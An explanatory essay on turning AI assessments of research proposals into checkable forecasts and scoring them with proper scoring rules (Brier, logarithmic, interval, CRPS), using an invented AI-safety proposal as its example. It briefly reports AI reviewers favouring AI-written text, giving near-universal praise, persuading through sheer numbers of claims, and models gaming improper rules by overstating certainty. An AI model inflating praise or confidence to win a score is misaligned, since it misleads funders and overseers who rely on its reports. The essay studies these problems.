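# Scoring AI assessments of research proposals against what the research later found

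## From an assessment of a proposal to a forecast that can be checked

Research funders and laboratories have begun to use AI systems, chiefly large language models, to judge research proposals. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) describes how the funder La Caixa has a language model score the proposals it receives. Two human experts then briefly review the lowest-scoring ones, and La Caixa rejects a proposal without a full review if the model and both experts judge it weak. An assessment is a judgement of this kind, in words or numbers, of whether proposed research will achieve its aims. It amounts to a prediction, so one can check it by stating it as a forecast, finding out what the research later showed, and scoring the difference.

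An invented proposal from AI safety serves as an example. Language models sometimes abandon a correct answer when the user objects. A team tests its model on 1,000 questions that it first answers correctly, and finds that it abandons its answer on 40% of them when the user objects. The team proposes a new training method in which the model practises on conversations where a user objects, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly, and earns reward only for ending on the correct answer. The team expects the method to halve the rate of abandoned correct answers to 20% within six months.

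Two AI systems assess the proposal. The first is enthusiastic and writes that the method treats the cause of the failure rather than a symptom, that the plan is well scoped and the team strong, and that a reduction by half is very likely. The second is guarded and writes that the model may just learn to be stubborn, that gains on the test may not carry over to other subjects, and that a reduction by half is possible but far from certain.

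### What a reader's approval measures

Suppose ten researchers read both assessments before anyone has trained the model, and eight prefer the enthusiastic one. Their vote may well carry some information, since researchers know something about training methods. But the split would be the same if they had preferred it for its confidence or tidy paragraphs, and we can't tell from the vote alone which was the case.

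*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison of how people and AI systems rate research proposals. Experts conceived eight projects, and for each one a graduate student or postdoc who works on the topic wrote a one-page proposal. Three AI assistants of mid-2025 (ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek) also each wrote a proposal for each project from the same title, background and goal, for a total of 32. All the proposals followed one template, and the researchers lightly corrected the spelling and grammar of the human-written ones. Four senior researchers, all co-authors of the paper, and two newer AI models then scored every proposal from 1 to 5 on clarity, methods, resources and feasibility, without being told who had written it.

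| Reviewer | Mean score, AI-written plans | Mean score, human-written plans |
|---|---|---|
| Four human reviewers | 3.51 | 3.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.47 | 3.59 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 4.41 | 3.47 |

The AI reviewers and the human panel both scored the human-written plans near 3.5. They disagreed almost entirely about the AI-written plans, which the AI reviewers preferred in all eight projects and the human panel preferred in three. Liu and colleagues call this a pro-AI bias, and some of their data fit that reading. Based on their breakdown by aspect, the gap is more than a point on clarity and on resource planning, compared with roughly 0.6 to 0.75 on methods and on feasibility, so it is widest where a polished, exhaustive text has most to gain. But as they note, the task had no ground-truth answer. The AI reviewers may have overrated polish, or the human panel, whose members often disagreed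 with one another, may have missed real merit, and more ratings of the same plans would not show which.

Other work makes it more likely that the first explanation is at least partly right. *Style over Substance?* (2026) reports that the wording of a paper can change the outcome of an AI review even when the research content stays the same, so a difference in merit cannot be the cause there. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), people compared 15 pairs of papers in which AI reviewers had scored the AI-written paper far above the human-written one. They judged the human-written paper superior in 56.7% of cases and the AI-written one in 33.3%. The sample is small, and this is again a comparison of human opinions with AI opinions.

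A reviewer can also be enthusiastic out of habit. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) counted phrases such as "highly recommend" and "significant contribution" in reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, 16 of 50 by a GPT model and 44 of 192 by people. A reader learns almost nothing about a paper from praise that a system gives to 47 papers in 50. If the enthusiastic system in the example behaves like that, a reader learns little from its "very likely" and can't detect the habit from a single assessment.

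*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that a careful human reader would see through an assessment that is persuasive but wrong. The preprint, first released in June 2026 and since revised, reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people. In three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy stance from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, even though the debaters had picked the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In the fourth experiment, an AI system was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

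The AI systems seem to have persuaded people through the number of checkable claims they made, which is directly relevant to written assessments. They made about 37 such claims per conversation. When the researchers held them to human message lengths and typing speeds, the figure fell to about 12 and their advantage over debaters disappeared. Across conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did (R² of 0.89 against 0.75). The share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (r = 0.05) with participants' sense that the other party had lied or made things up.

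The participants were paid members of the public discussing politics with AI systems instructed to persuade them, and most of the effect on their attitudes had faded when the researchers asked again five to ten months later. A specialist reading an assessment of a training method is in a different position, which Hackenburg and colleagues did not test. But a text can persuade readers through the sheer number of its specific claims, and the enthusiastic assessment may be persuasive for that reason.

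Comparing the AI system with experts does not solve the problem either. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* first asks whether model scores correlate with expert review scores, and treats this as a minimum condition for giving models any role. A funder who wants to save reviewers' time has good reason to ask this. But a model that agreed perfectly with the experts would repeat all their mistakes, which only the results of the research can reveal.

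### The parts of a test

To use results, a tester needs more than a proposal and an opinion about it.

| Part | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The research plan under judgement | A training method to cut the failure rate from 40% to 20% |
| Assessment | The judgement of whether the plan will achieve its aim | "Very likely" from one system, "possible but far from assured" from the other |
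| Forecast question | A question about the result that has a definite answer | Will the failure rate be 20% or lower? |
| Resolution criterion | The rule, fixed in advance, that decides how the forecast question is answered | The rate on the same 1,000 questions, as the team reports it by 30 June 2027; no report counts as "no" |
| Realized outcome | What people observed once they had carried out the research | A rate of 24%, so "no" |
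| Score | A number for how far the forecast lay from the outcome | Depends on the scoring rule |

The resolution criterion needs the most care. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for the track record of past forecasts of ten years or more. He found it hard to learn much from them, first because forecasters had often stated them too imprecisely for anyone to judge their accuracy.

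*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes how staff at the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, could attach forecasts to the write-ups in which they recommended grants. The template had fields for a probability, a yes/no claim or an interval, and a date. Some forecasts are easy to check, such as a 20% chance that at least one human challenge trial of a COVID-19 vaccine candidate would take place by 1 July 2022. Others are hard to check even though they include a probability and a date. One gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think the grantee's work "very good" after two years, so the outcome is again a reader's approval. Another gave a 60% chance that a grantee would hire analysts and support staff within three months and several senior people within six to nine, but it doesn't specify what to record if the grantee hires only the analysts.

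By March 2022 the staff had made 2,850 predictions, scored 743 of them as true or false, and marked a further 115 "Not Assessed". Events they had given a probability of 90% or more happened only slightly more than half the time, but only eight of those predictions had been settled, so this is weak evidence of overconfidence. Prieto also notes that the person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and may have scored ambiguous cases generously. In the example, neither the team nor whoever runs the AI systems should decide whether 20% was reached.

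When the forecaster is a language model, the date of the question also matters. A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. *Experiments or Outcomes?* (Mohammadi, Gaur and Ferraro, 2026) gives the documented cutoffs of several models, including October 2023 for GPT-4o and January 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A result that first appeared in mid-2024 therefore came after GPT-4o's cutoff but may be in Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data.

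In a retrospective test, the answers are already known when the model makes its forecasts. The tester can therefore score hundreds of questions in a day, but some answers may have reached the model. Using only questions from after the cutoff reduces that risk but doesn't eliminate it, as Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge, because a paper may have circulated earlier as a preprint or in summaries.

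In a prospective test, the tester records the forecast before anyone knows the answer, so the answer cannot leak into the forecast. The drawback is the wait for the result, which in the example lasts until the middle of 2027.

### Turning the enthusiastic assessment into questions

One phrase in the enthusiastic assessment, "a reduction by half is very likely", comes close to a forecast. One could reduce the assessment to a verdict of "feasible" or "infeasible", the labels that Mohammadi and colleagues have models give to scientific claims. Such a verdict is easy to mark right or wrong, but a system that is almost certain a claim is feasible would give the same answer as one that leans only slightly that way. Both assessments in the example might come out as "feasible".

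A probability preserves the difference between an enthusiastic assessment and a guarded one. One reason Open Philanthropy gives for forecasting in numbers is that probabilities reduce the misunderstandings that vague verbal assessments cause. If a reader decides that "very likely" means 85%, the score will partly reflect the reader's interpretation, so the tester should ask the system itself for the probability that the rate will be 20% or lower under the stated criterion. The enthusiastic system might answer 85% and the guarded one 40%.

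The outcome was 24%, so the answer to the question is "no", and the guarded system's forecast was closer. This does not yet show that it is the better forecaster, because events with a true probability of 85% still fail to happen about one time in seven. It takes many such questions to tell the two systems apart. The yes/no form also leaves out the size of the effect. A fall from 40% to 24% removes two fifths of the failures, which is useful, but it is scored the same as no improvement.

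A second form of forecast is a choice between two proposals. Suppose another team proposes to reduce the same failure by having the model check a reference text before it replies. The forecaster predicts which of the two methods will leave the lower failure rate on the 1,000 questions. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) calls this comparative empirical forecasting, in which the forecaster is given a research goal and two candidate ideas and predicts which will do better on a benchmark (a standard test). A funder with money for only one project needs this kind of prediction. Difficulties that affect both methods alike, such as an unusually hard test, usually have little effect on which one does better. The tester can also shuffle the order of the two ideas, so that a forecaster who always picks the first will be right only about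 half the time.

Forecasting which of two ideas will do better doesn't show whether either is any good. If one method leaves the failure rate at 38% and the other at 39%, a forecaster who picked the first is correct, even though both methods barely work. Scoring the forecast also requires a result for both ideas, and a funder who turns one down will normally never see its result. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) notes that implementing both ideas would give the answer, which is rigorous but expensive. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success* instead takes its winners from public leaderboards, which is far cheaper but leaves out ideas that never got a published score.

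In the third form, the forecaster estimates the failure rate and gives a range expected to contain it with 80% probability. The enthusiastic system might estimate 15%, with a range from 10% to 21%, and the guarded one 27%, with a range from 16% to 38%. The outcome was 24%, so the first estimate was off by nine points and the second by three, and only the second range contained the outcome. This form keeps the most information, but it works only where somebody will measure a quantity. The scoring also has to penalize wide ranges, because otherwise a forecaster could always be safe by answering "between 0% and 100%".

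None of these questions tests the reasons given in the assessments. One claim in the enthusiastic assessment was that the method treats the cause of the failure. To check this, a tester has to work out what would follow if it were true. One possible consequence is that the failure rate should also fall by at least a third on subjects absent from the practice conversations. Similarly, "The plan is well scoped" might become a question about whether the team reports on time. A page of praise can yield half a dozen questions this way, but their answers are correlated. If the project collapses in the second month, a forecaster who believed in it gets all six wrong, so six questions on one proposal are much weaker evidence than one question on each of six proposals.

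### Idea, execution and importance

"This is a strong proposal" can mean that the idea is sound, that this team will carry it out well, or that success would matter. People who assess proposals mix these meanings. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) collected reviewers' comments on research ideas before anyone had tried them. One reviewer wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". The reviewer was judging the idea's importance on the assumption that it would succeed. The same reviewer then warned that the method might not work at all, but someone who saw only a high score for the idea could easily mistake that score for a prediction that the method would work.

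Importance needs a separate question, because a lower failure rate on 1,000 test questions doesn't show whether the people who use the model will get better answers. Soundness and execution are harder to separate, because the result depends on both. Suppose the failure rate falls to 20% if and only if the idea is sound and the team does its work well, and that these are independent. A forecaster who gives the idea an 80% chance and the team 60% will forecast 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. Another who gives the idea 50% and the team 96% will also forecast 48%. The two will receive the same score whatever happens, even though they hold quite different views of the idea.

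Suppose the idea was sound, but the team bought cheap practice conversations, and a fifth of them had a wrong answer marked as correct. The model was therefore sometimes rewarded for giving way to a mistaken user, and the rate came out at 24%. A year later, another team repeats the work with clean data and gets the rate down to 17%. The original question still resolved as "no", so the enthusiastic system lost points even though it was right about the idea. Its mistake was calling the team strong. The guarded system gained points, although neither of its stated worries, stubbornness and narrow gains, contributed to the shortfall. Errors can also make an idea look better than it is. If some of the test questions had slipped into the practice conversations, an unsound method might have reached 20%.

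An obvious fix is to make the question conditional, asking whether the rate will be 20% or lower if a competent team carries out the method as written. The forecaster then knows which judgement to give. But somebody must decide whether the team was competent, and it is tempting to say it was not after seeing a disappointing result. If the condition is not met, the forecast is not scored. The unscored cases will not be a random sample, since some ideas are hard to execute because they are vague or impractical.

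Si and colleagues came about as close to meeting the condition as anyone has with real projects. They interviewed and screened researchers, and 43 of them each carried out a randomly assigned idea from either a human expert or a language model, spending 103 hours on average. The researchers could adjust experimental details but not the proposed method. Reviewers then rated how faithful each project was to its idea, and the averages were nearly equal, at 6.5 out of 10 for the human ideas and 6.4 for the AI ones. Code quality was also equal. Because the ideas were assigned at random, differences in the researchers' skill should roughly cancel out between the groups. The AI ideas' scores fell further after execution than the human ideas' scores did, and the most likely reason was therefore the ideas themselves.

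It is still hard to separate the quality of a single idea from the quality of its execution, because random assignment evens out skill only across many projects. The faithfulness score of 6.4 out of 10 is some way short of "as written", and the reviewers who gave it had already seen the results. In six projects, all with AI ideas, the researchers replaced a planned evaluation by human raters with an automatic one to save time and money. A reviewer of one of these projects then criticized the lack of manual evaluation, which could be a fault of the execution or of an idea that took too much time and money to carry out. Si and colleagues checked that leaving out the six projects did not change their conclusions. They dropped one further project because its idea was so vague that the researcher would have had to invent the method.

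Asking both the plain question and the conditional one is still useful. If the enthusiastic system gives 85% to the first and 88% to the second, the small gap implies almost no risk from the team, and the mislabelled data count against that judgement. The tester can also write down in advance what competence requires, say at least 98% correct labels and no overlap with the test questions, and have someone check this before seeing the failure rate. In the example, that check would catch the bad data and void the conditional question. It could not produce the 17% figure, which required a second team to repeat the work.

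## How proper scoring rules reward accuracy

To compare forecasters over many questions, a tester needs a rule for scoring their answers. Suppose a funder has ten proposals, each with its own yes/no question, and three succeed. Assessor A liked every proposal and gave each an 80% chance of success. Assessor B read none, but knew that about three in ten such projects succeed, and gave each 30%. Assessor C read them all and gave 70% to three, of which two succeeded, and 10% to the other seven, of which one succeeded.

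### The Brier score

The usual rule for yes/no questions comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a rule that would not encourage forecasters to state probabilities they didn't believe. His rule squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), then averages the squares over all the forecasts. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 1 for one who is always certain and always wrong.

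C's two successes at 70% each add 0.3² = 0.09 to its total, and the failure at 70% adds 0.7² = 0.49. The success at 10% adds 0.81, which is more than half of the total, and the six failures at 10% add 0.01 each. The sum is 1.54, so C's Brier score is 0.154. B scores 0.21 and A scores 0.46.

Brier himself added the squared error on "no rain" to the squared error on "rain", which doubles every score. His worked example also has ten forecasts and three rainy occasions, and he gives a constant forecast of 30% a score of 0.42, where a modern author would write 0.21. Comparing an old paper's scores with new ones therefore requires checking which version the old paper uses.

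Now suppose an assessor believes that a proposal will succeed with probability q, and states the probability p. If the proposal succeeds, which the assessor expects with probability q, the cost is (1 − p)². If it fails, the cost is p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The number the assessor states doesn't affect the last term, q(1 − q). The term before it is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the assessor expects the best score by stating exactly what it believes. Gneiting and Raftery call a rule with this property strictly proper in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005 report, published in a statistics journal in 2007). Under a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, no answer has a better expected score than the honest one, but another may do equally well.

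The same algebra shows why the score rewards accuracy as well as honesty. If two assessors judge many proposals of a kind that succeeds at rate q, the one whose stated probability is closer to q will score better on average, so an honest assessor with inaccurate beliefs will still score badly.

### An improper rule, and how to exploit it

Averaging the unsquared distance between probability and outcome (the absolute error) rewards exaggeration. An assessor who believes 70% and states p expects an error of 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p, which falls as p rises. Stating 70% gives an expected error of 0.42, while stating 100% gives 0.30. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration worsens the expected score from 0.21 to 0.30. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, show that a forecaster lowers the expected absolute error by rounding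 any belief other than exactly 50% to 0% or 100%.

Assessor D holds the same opinions as C but rounds them to 100% for C's three favourites and 0% for the other seven. D's absolute error is 0.20 and C's is 0.28, so a tester using this rule would conclude that D is the better forecaster, even though D has only discarded information. D's Brier score is 0.20, which is worse than C's 0.154. Rewarding assessors by absolute error, whether they are people or language models in training, teaches them to report more certainty than they have.

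### How two proper rules treat a confident error

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is again better. (Many authors drop the minus sign and treat higher as better.) An assessor who believes the probability is q but states p expects a score of −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and setting the derivative to zero gives the minimum at p = q. On the ten proposals A scores 1.19, B 0.61 and C 0.49, the same order as under the Brier score. The two rules differ most when a forecaster is confident and wrong.

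| Probability given to a proposal that then fails | Brier cost | Logarithmic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

Raising a forecast from 90% to 99.9% increases the Brier penalty for a failed proposal by less than a quarter but triples the logarithmic penalty. D, who was certain about ten proposals and wrong about two of them, has an infinite logarithmic score, which no number of later successes can make finite.

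A fairer comparison of the rules is to look at an assessor who overstates a probability by nine percentage points. If the assessor says 59% when the true chance is 50%, the Brier score worsens by 0.0081 on average. It worsens by the same amount if the assessor says 99% when the true chance is 90%. The logarithmic score worsens by 0.016 in the first case and by 0.144 in the second, nearly nine times as much, because the assessor has put the chance of failure at 1% instead of 10%.

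Whether this is desirable depends on how the forecasts will be used. One funder might back any proposal with more than a 20% chance of success because a success would be worth a great deal, while another might require 60%. Gneiting and Raftery present a theorem by Schervish that writes each proper rule for yes/no questions, under mild conditions, as a weighted average of the losses that forecasts cause to funders with different thresholds (they speak of cost-loss ratios). The Brier score gives all thresholds equal weight, while the logarithmic score gives a threshold t the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1. For choosing among ordinary proposals, where nobody's threshold is 99.9%, the Brier score seems the more sensible default. For a question such as whether an experiment will cause a serious accident, the difference between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand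 may matter more than anything else, but it barely affects the Brier score.

The choice of rule also matters when a developer uses it to train a forecaster. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on about 7,000 resolved news questions under each of five proper rules, keeping everything else the same. They then tested the five resulting models on 965 further questions. Before this training, the model had a Brier score of 0.186. Training on either the Brier score or the logarithmic score lowered it to about 0.165. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies fell from 0.110 to 0.057 with the Brier score and to 0.043 with the logarithmic score, but only to 0.095 with a rule that concentrates its weight around 50%. The main comparison has one training run per rule, so the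 small differences may be chance. However, one would expect the last result, because that rule gives little weight to errors at the low probabilities where most of the answers lay. Turtel and colleagues also limited all forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which caps the logarithmic penalty at 6.9. A tester who uses the logarithmic score on language models will probably need a similar limit, because otherwise a single wrong forecast of 100% would decide the comparison.

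### Taking a Brier score apart

C could have a better score than B because its probabilities match what happens (calibration) or because it gives higher probabilities to the proposals that succeed (discrimination). Murphy, in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), split the Brier score so that a tester can see each contribution:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

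To calculate the terms, the tester groups forecasts that have the same stated probability and finds the share of successes in each group. Calibration error is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and its share of successes, weighted by group size. Resolution, which is unrelated to a question's resolution criterion, is the average squared gap between each group's share of successes and the overall share, weighted the same way. Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the overall share of successes, so it depends on the proposals and not on the forecaster.

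C gave three proposals a 0.7 probability of success, and 2/3 of them succeeded. It gave the other seven a probability of 0.1, and 1/7 of them succeeded. The share of successes across all ten was 0.3.

- Calibration error: 0.3 × (0.667 − 0.7)² + 0.7 × (0.143 − 0.1)² = 0.0016
- Resolution: 0.3 × (0.667 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0.143 − 0.3)² = 0.0576
- Uncertainty: 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21

Together these give 0.0016 − 0.0576 + 0.21 = 0.154. A and B each have only one group, so its share of successes equals the overall share and their resolution is zero. A's calibration error is (0.3 − 0.8)² = 0.25, and B's is zero.

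Siegert's derivation in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* makes the terms easier to picture. If C's forecasts were corrected with hindsight, so that every 0.7 became 0.667 and every 0.1 became 0.143, they would score 0.1524. Calibration error is how much worse C's actual score is than this (0.154 − 0.1524), and resolution is how much better the corrected score is than that of a constant forecast at the base rate (0.21 − 0.1524).

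The split matters because someone other than the forecaster can correct poor calibration. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts, and rain followed only half of those that put its chance at 80% or more. A user who knew this could read "80% or more" as "half". The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that such statistical correction can always improve calibration but cannot add resolution. A funder who noticed A's optimism could replace each 80% with 30% and would then have B's forecasts. No correction would turn A's forecasts into C's, because A gave every proposal the same probability.

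With so few proposals, the three terms are poor estimates. Splitting the ten proposals at random into groups of three and seven would give an average resolution of 0.023, about 40% of C's figure. If C had given ten slightly different probabilities, each group would contain a single proposal with a share of 0 or 1, and the resolution would be the maximum of 0.21 regardless of what C knew. Testers therefore usually group nearby probabilities into bins, but the three terms then no longer add up exactly to the original score, as Siegert explains. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* adds that decomposing a sample's score gives an overly optimistic estimate of the score that recalibration could achieve. The corrections of C's probabilities to 0.667 and 0.143 come from the same outcomes used to score them, and they might well worsen C's score on the next ten proposals.

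### Plain accuracy and the base rate

Many evaluations of AI systems report accuracy, the share of questions on which the system's probability fell on the right side of 50%. Assessor E puts the same proposals above and below 50% as C does, but gives 51% where C gives 70% and 49% where C gives 10%.

| Assessor | Stated probabilities | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% for all | 30% | 0.46 |
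| B | 30% for all | 70% | 0.21 |
| C | 70% for three, 10% for seven | 80% | 0.154 |
| D | 100% for three, 0% for seven | 80% | 0.20 |
| E | 51% for three, 49% for seven | 80% | 0.244 |

C, D and E have the same accuracy, yet a funder relying on D would treat seven proposals as hopeless when one of them was about to succeed, and one relying on E would treat every decision as a coin toss. Accuracy is a proper rule (Gneiting and Raftery list it as the zero-one score), but not a strictly proper one. An assessor can't expect a better score by reporting a probability on the opposite side of 50% from its actual estimate, but every probability on the same side earns the same score.

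B's 70% accuracy shows a different problem, since B didn't read the proposals. If only one proposal in twenty had succeeded, an assessor who always said "no" would have been right 95% of the time. The Brier score has the same problem. At that success rate, a constant forecast of 5% would have scored 0.0475, which looks far better than C's 0.154 but requires no skill.

So a forecaster's score should be compared with the score they would have got on the same questions by always predicting the base rate. The usual comparison is a skill score, 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ reference score), which is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one who matches the reference, and negative for one who does worse. With the base rate as the reference, C's skill is 1 − 0.154/0.21, or about 27%, and A's is −119%.

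Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, show that how good a forecaster looks can depend heavily on the reference forecast. They asked six language models for probabilities on 3,000 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket, giving them only the wording of each question. On questions settled from the end of June 2025 onward, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.234. This is better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, but worse than the 0.216 from always forecasting the base rate, which doesn't require reading the individual questions. The four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, a skill of 11% to 15% relative to the base rate. These results may overstate their forecasting ability, because some of those models have listed training cutoffs later than June 2025 and could have seen some of the answers.

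Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that no proper score that averages over separate forecasts can give all uninformed forecasts the same score, so there is no single "no skill" score to measure from. C's skill rises from 27% to 38% if it is measured against a constant forecast of 50%, and to 30% if it is measured against a 40% base rate from an earlier round of proposals. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest requiring a forecaster to beat the best uninformed forecast, which here is B's, with a score of 0.21. This standard is slightly strict, since nobody knows beforehand that exactly 30% will succeed, but it seems better to err on the strict side.

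A skill score is generally not proper when its reference score is calculated from the outcomes of the same test. If successes are rarer than failures, the reference score shrinks as successes get fewer, so each error counts for more when there are few successes. A forecaster can therefore gain a little by stating every probability slightly lower than they believe it to be. Gneiting and Raftery report Murphy's finding that this gain vanishes as the number of forecasts grows. A tester can avoid the problem by taking the base rate from other data, or by ranking forecasters on their plain Brier scores and reporting the skill score only as a description.

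### Forecasts of a quantity

Some questions ask for a number, such as how much a training method will reduce a failure rate. Suppose each of the three successful proposals reduces it by 20 points and the other seven don't change it. Assessor B still knows only the base rate and must give the same number for every proposal. The median reduction is 0 points, because seven of the ten results are zero, and the mean is 6 points.

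If the tester scores by absolute error, B does best with the median, which is 0. That answer is off by 20 points three times in ten, for an average error of 6, while the mean, 6, is off by 8.4 on average. If the tester squares the errors, B does best with the mean, which has an average squared error of 84, compared with 120 for the median. Because the same beliefs lead to different answers under different rules, a tester who asks for a "best estimate" without naming the rule is partly scoring a guess about what the question meant.

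A scoring rule can rank the wrong forecaster first if it doesn't suit the quantity being forecast. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and three forecasters. A statistician knew how the simulation worked and stated the true mean each day, an optimist always said 5, and a pessimist always said 0.05. The statistician did best under squared error (5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist). But the pessimist narrowly beat the statistician under absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), and the optimist won under relative error, another common measure. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters the scoring rule in advance, or asking for a particular quantity, such as the median, and using a rule that suits it. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) found the same problem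 in forecasts of when an event will happen. Absolute error ranked the wrong forecaster first when applied to stated means (0.706 against 0.729), but the right one first when applied to stated medians (0.686 against 0.754).

A forecaster can also state a whole distribution, such as a 70% chance of no reduction and a 30% chance of 20 points. The usual score for a distribution is the continuous ranked probability score, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces to Matheson and Winkler in 1976. For every possible threshold, the tester takes the forecast probability that the result will be at or below it, computes a Brier score for that yes/no forecast, and adds up (strictly, integrates) these scores over all thresholds. For B, the Brier score averages 0.21 at every threshold between 0 and 20 points and is zero elsewhere, so the total is 20 × 0.21 = 4.2 points. The score is in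 the same unit as the quantity being forecast, and it equals the absolute error when the forecaster states a single number. The tester can therefore compare B's distribution directly with B's single best answer, which scored 6. The distribution scores better because it includes the chance that a proposal will work.

For a forecaster who gives only a range, Gneiting and Raftery propose an interval score, which penalizes the width of the range and any miss. For an 80% range, the penalty is the width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome fell outside. In the earlier example of the team that hoped to halve its failure rate, the outcome was 24%. The guarded system's range of 16% to 38% gets a penalty of 22 points, and the enthusiastic system's range of 10% to 21% gets 11 + 10 × 3 = 41. A range of 0% to 100% would get 100.

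### How many questions a tester needs

C leads B by 0.056 on the ten proposals, but the standard error of that lead is about 0.08 because the difference between their scores varies widely from one proposal to the next. The lead is only 0.7 standard errors, so it could easily be luck. If one success had been among the seven proposals C doubted instead of the three it favoured, C would have scored 0.274 and lost to B.

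On a larger test, a well-calibrated forecaster who always says about 28% or about 72% scores roughly 0.08 on a question when the likelier outcome happens, which is 72% of the time, and roughly 0.52 when it doesn't. The expected Brier score is 0.20, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 per question. A forecaster who says 50% every time always scores 0.25. The skilled forecaster therefore leads by 0.05 on average, and the standard error of that lead is 0.2 divided by the square root of the number of questions.

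| Questions | Standard error | Lead of 0.05, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.8 |
| 41 | 0.031 | 1.6 |
| 132 | 0.017 | 2.9 |

Two of these sizes and the target of 0.20 come from the Predicting Replicability Challenge. The Center for Open Science, which ran the challenge, set the target and scored forecasts on 132 claims in the first round and 41 in the last. If a tester requires a lead of at least two standard errors, a forecaster this good would pass only about one time in three on 41 questions and about four times in five on 132. These figures assume that the questions are independent, which would not be true of half a dozen questions about the same proposal.

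Two competent forecasters usually differ by much less than 0.05, and separating them takes many more questions. Comparing them question by question helps a great deal, because hard questions tend to worsen both scores. In the test by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.183 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.192, each on about 1,500 questions. Opus 4.1 did better on matched questions, where the interval for the difference excludes zero, even though the 95% intervals for the separate scores overlap (0.173 to 0.193 and 0.181 to 0.203).

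For the same reason a tester should be wary of comparing scores from different sets of questions. Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports, and a set with more geopolitics would have made it look like a better forecaster. (There were only 34 questions on geopolitics, so the 0.102 is itself rough.)

### The limits of propriety

A proper scoring rule scores only the probability stated in an assessment. If another assessor copied C's ten probabilities and invented the reasons for them, both would score 0.154. In Turtel and colleagues' training runs, the reward likewise depended only on the final probability and the outcome, not on the model's written reasoning. The model trained on the logarithmic score wrote less than half as much as the one trained on the Brier score, and their Brier scores were almost the same. A good record is a reason to trust such a system's next probability,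 but it is much weaker evidence that the accompanying explanation is true.

Some researchers have tried to extend proper scoring to text. *ElicitationGPT* (2024) uses a language model to compare a written report with a reference text, then feeds the comparison into a numerical scoring rule. According to *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025), the guarantee of honesty holds in full only if the language model makes no reading errors, and directly asking a model to grade peer reviews can give fabricated comments a higher expected score. Scoring text still requires a trustworthy reference text, and a project's outcome does not provide one for the claim that a method "treats the cause of the failure".

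The proof of propriety also assumes that forecasters want to maximise their expected score, but in a contest with a single prize they want to come first. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95% instead, she wins if it happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. The winner of a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict college basketball results described doing something similar. He modelled what his competitors would probably submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

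Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can make honesty strictly the best strategy. They propose a lottery in which a better score raises the chance of winning, and with many independent questions it almost always picks the most accurate forecaster. A leaderboard of AI assessors has the same weakness as a fixed-rule contest if funders adopt only the top system. The incentive to win may not affect the model itself, but it does affect the developer, who can choose from many versions the one whose bold forecasts happened to come true.

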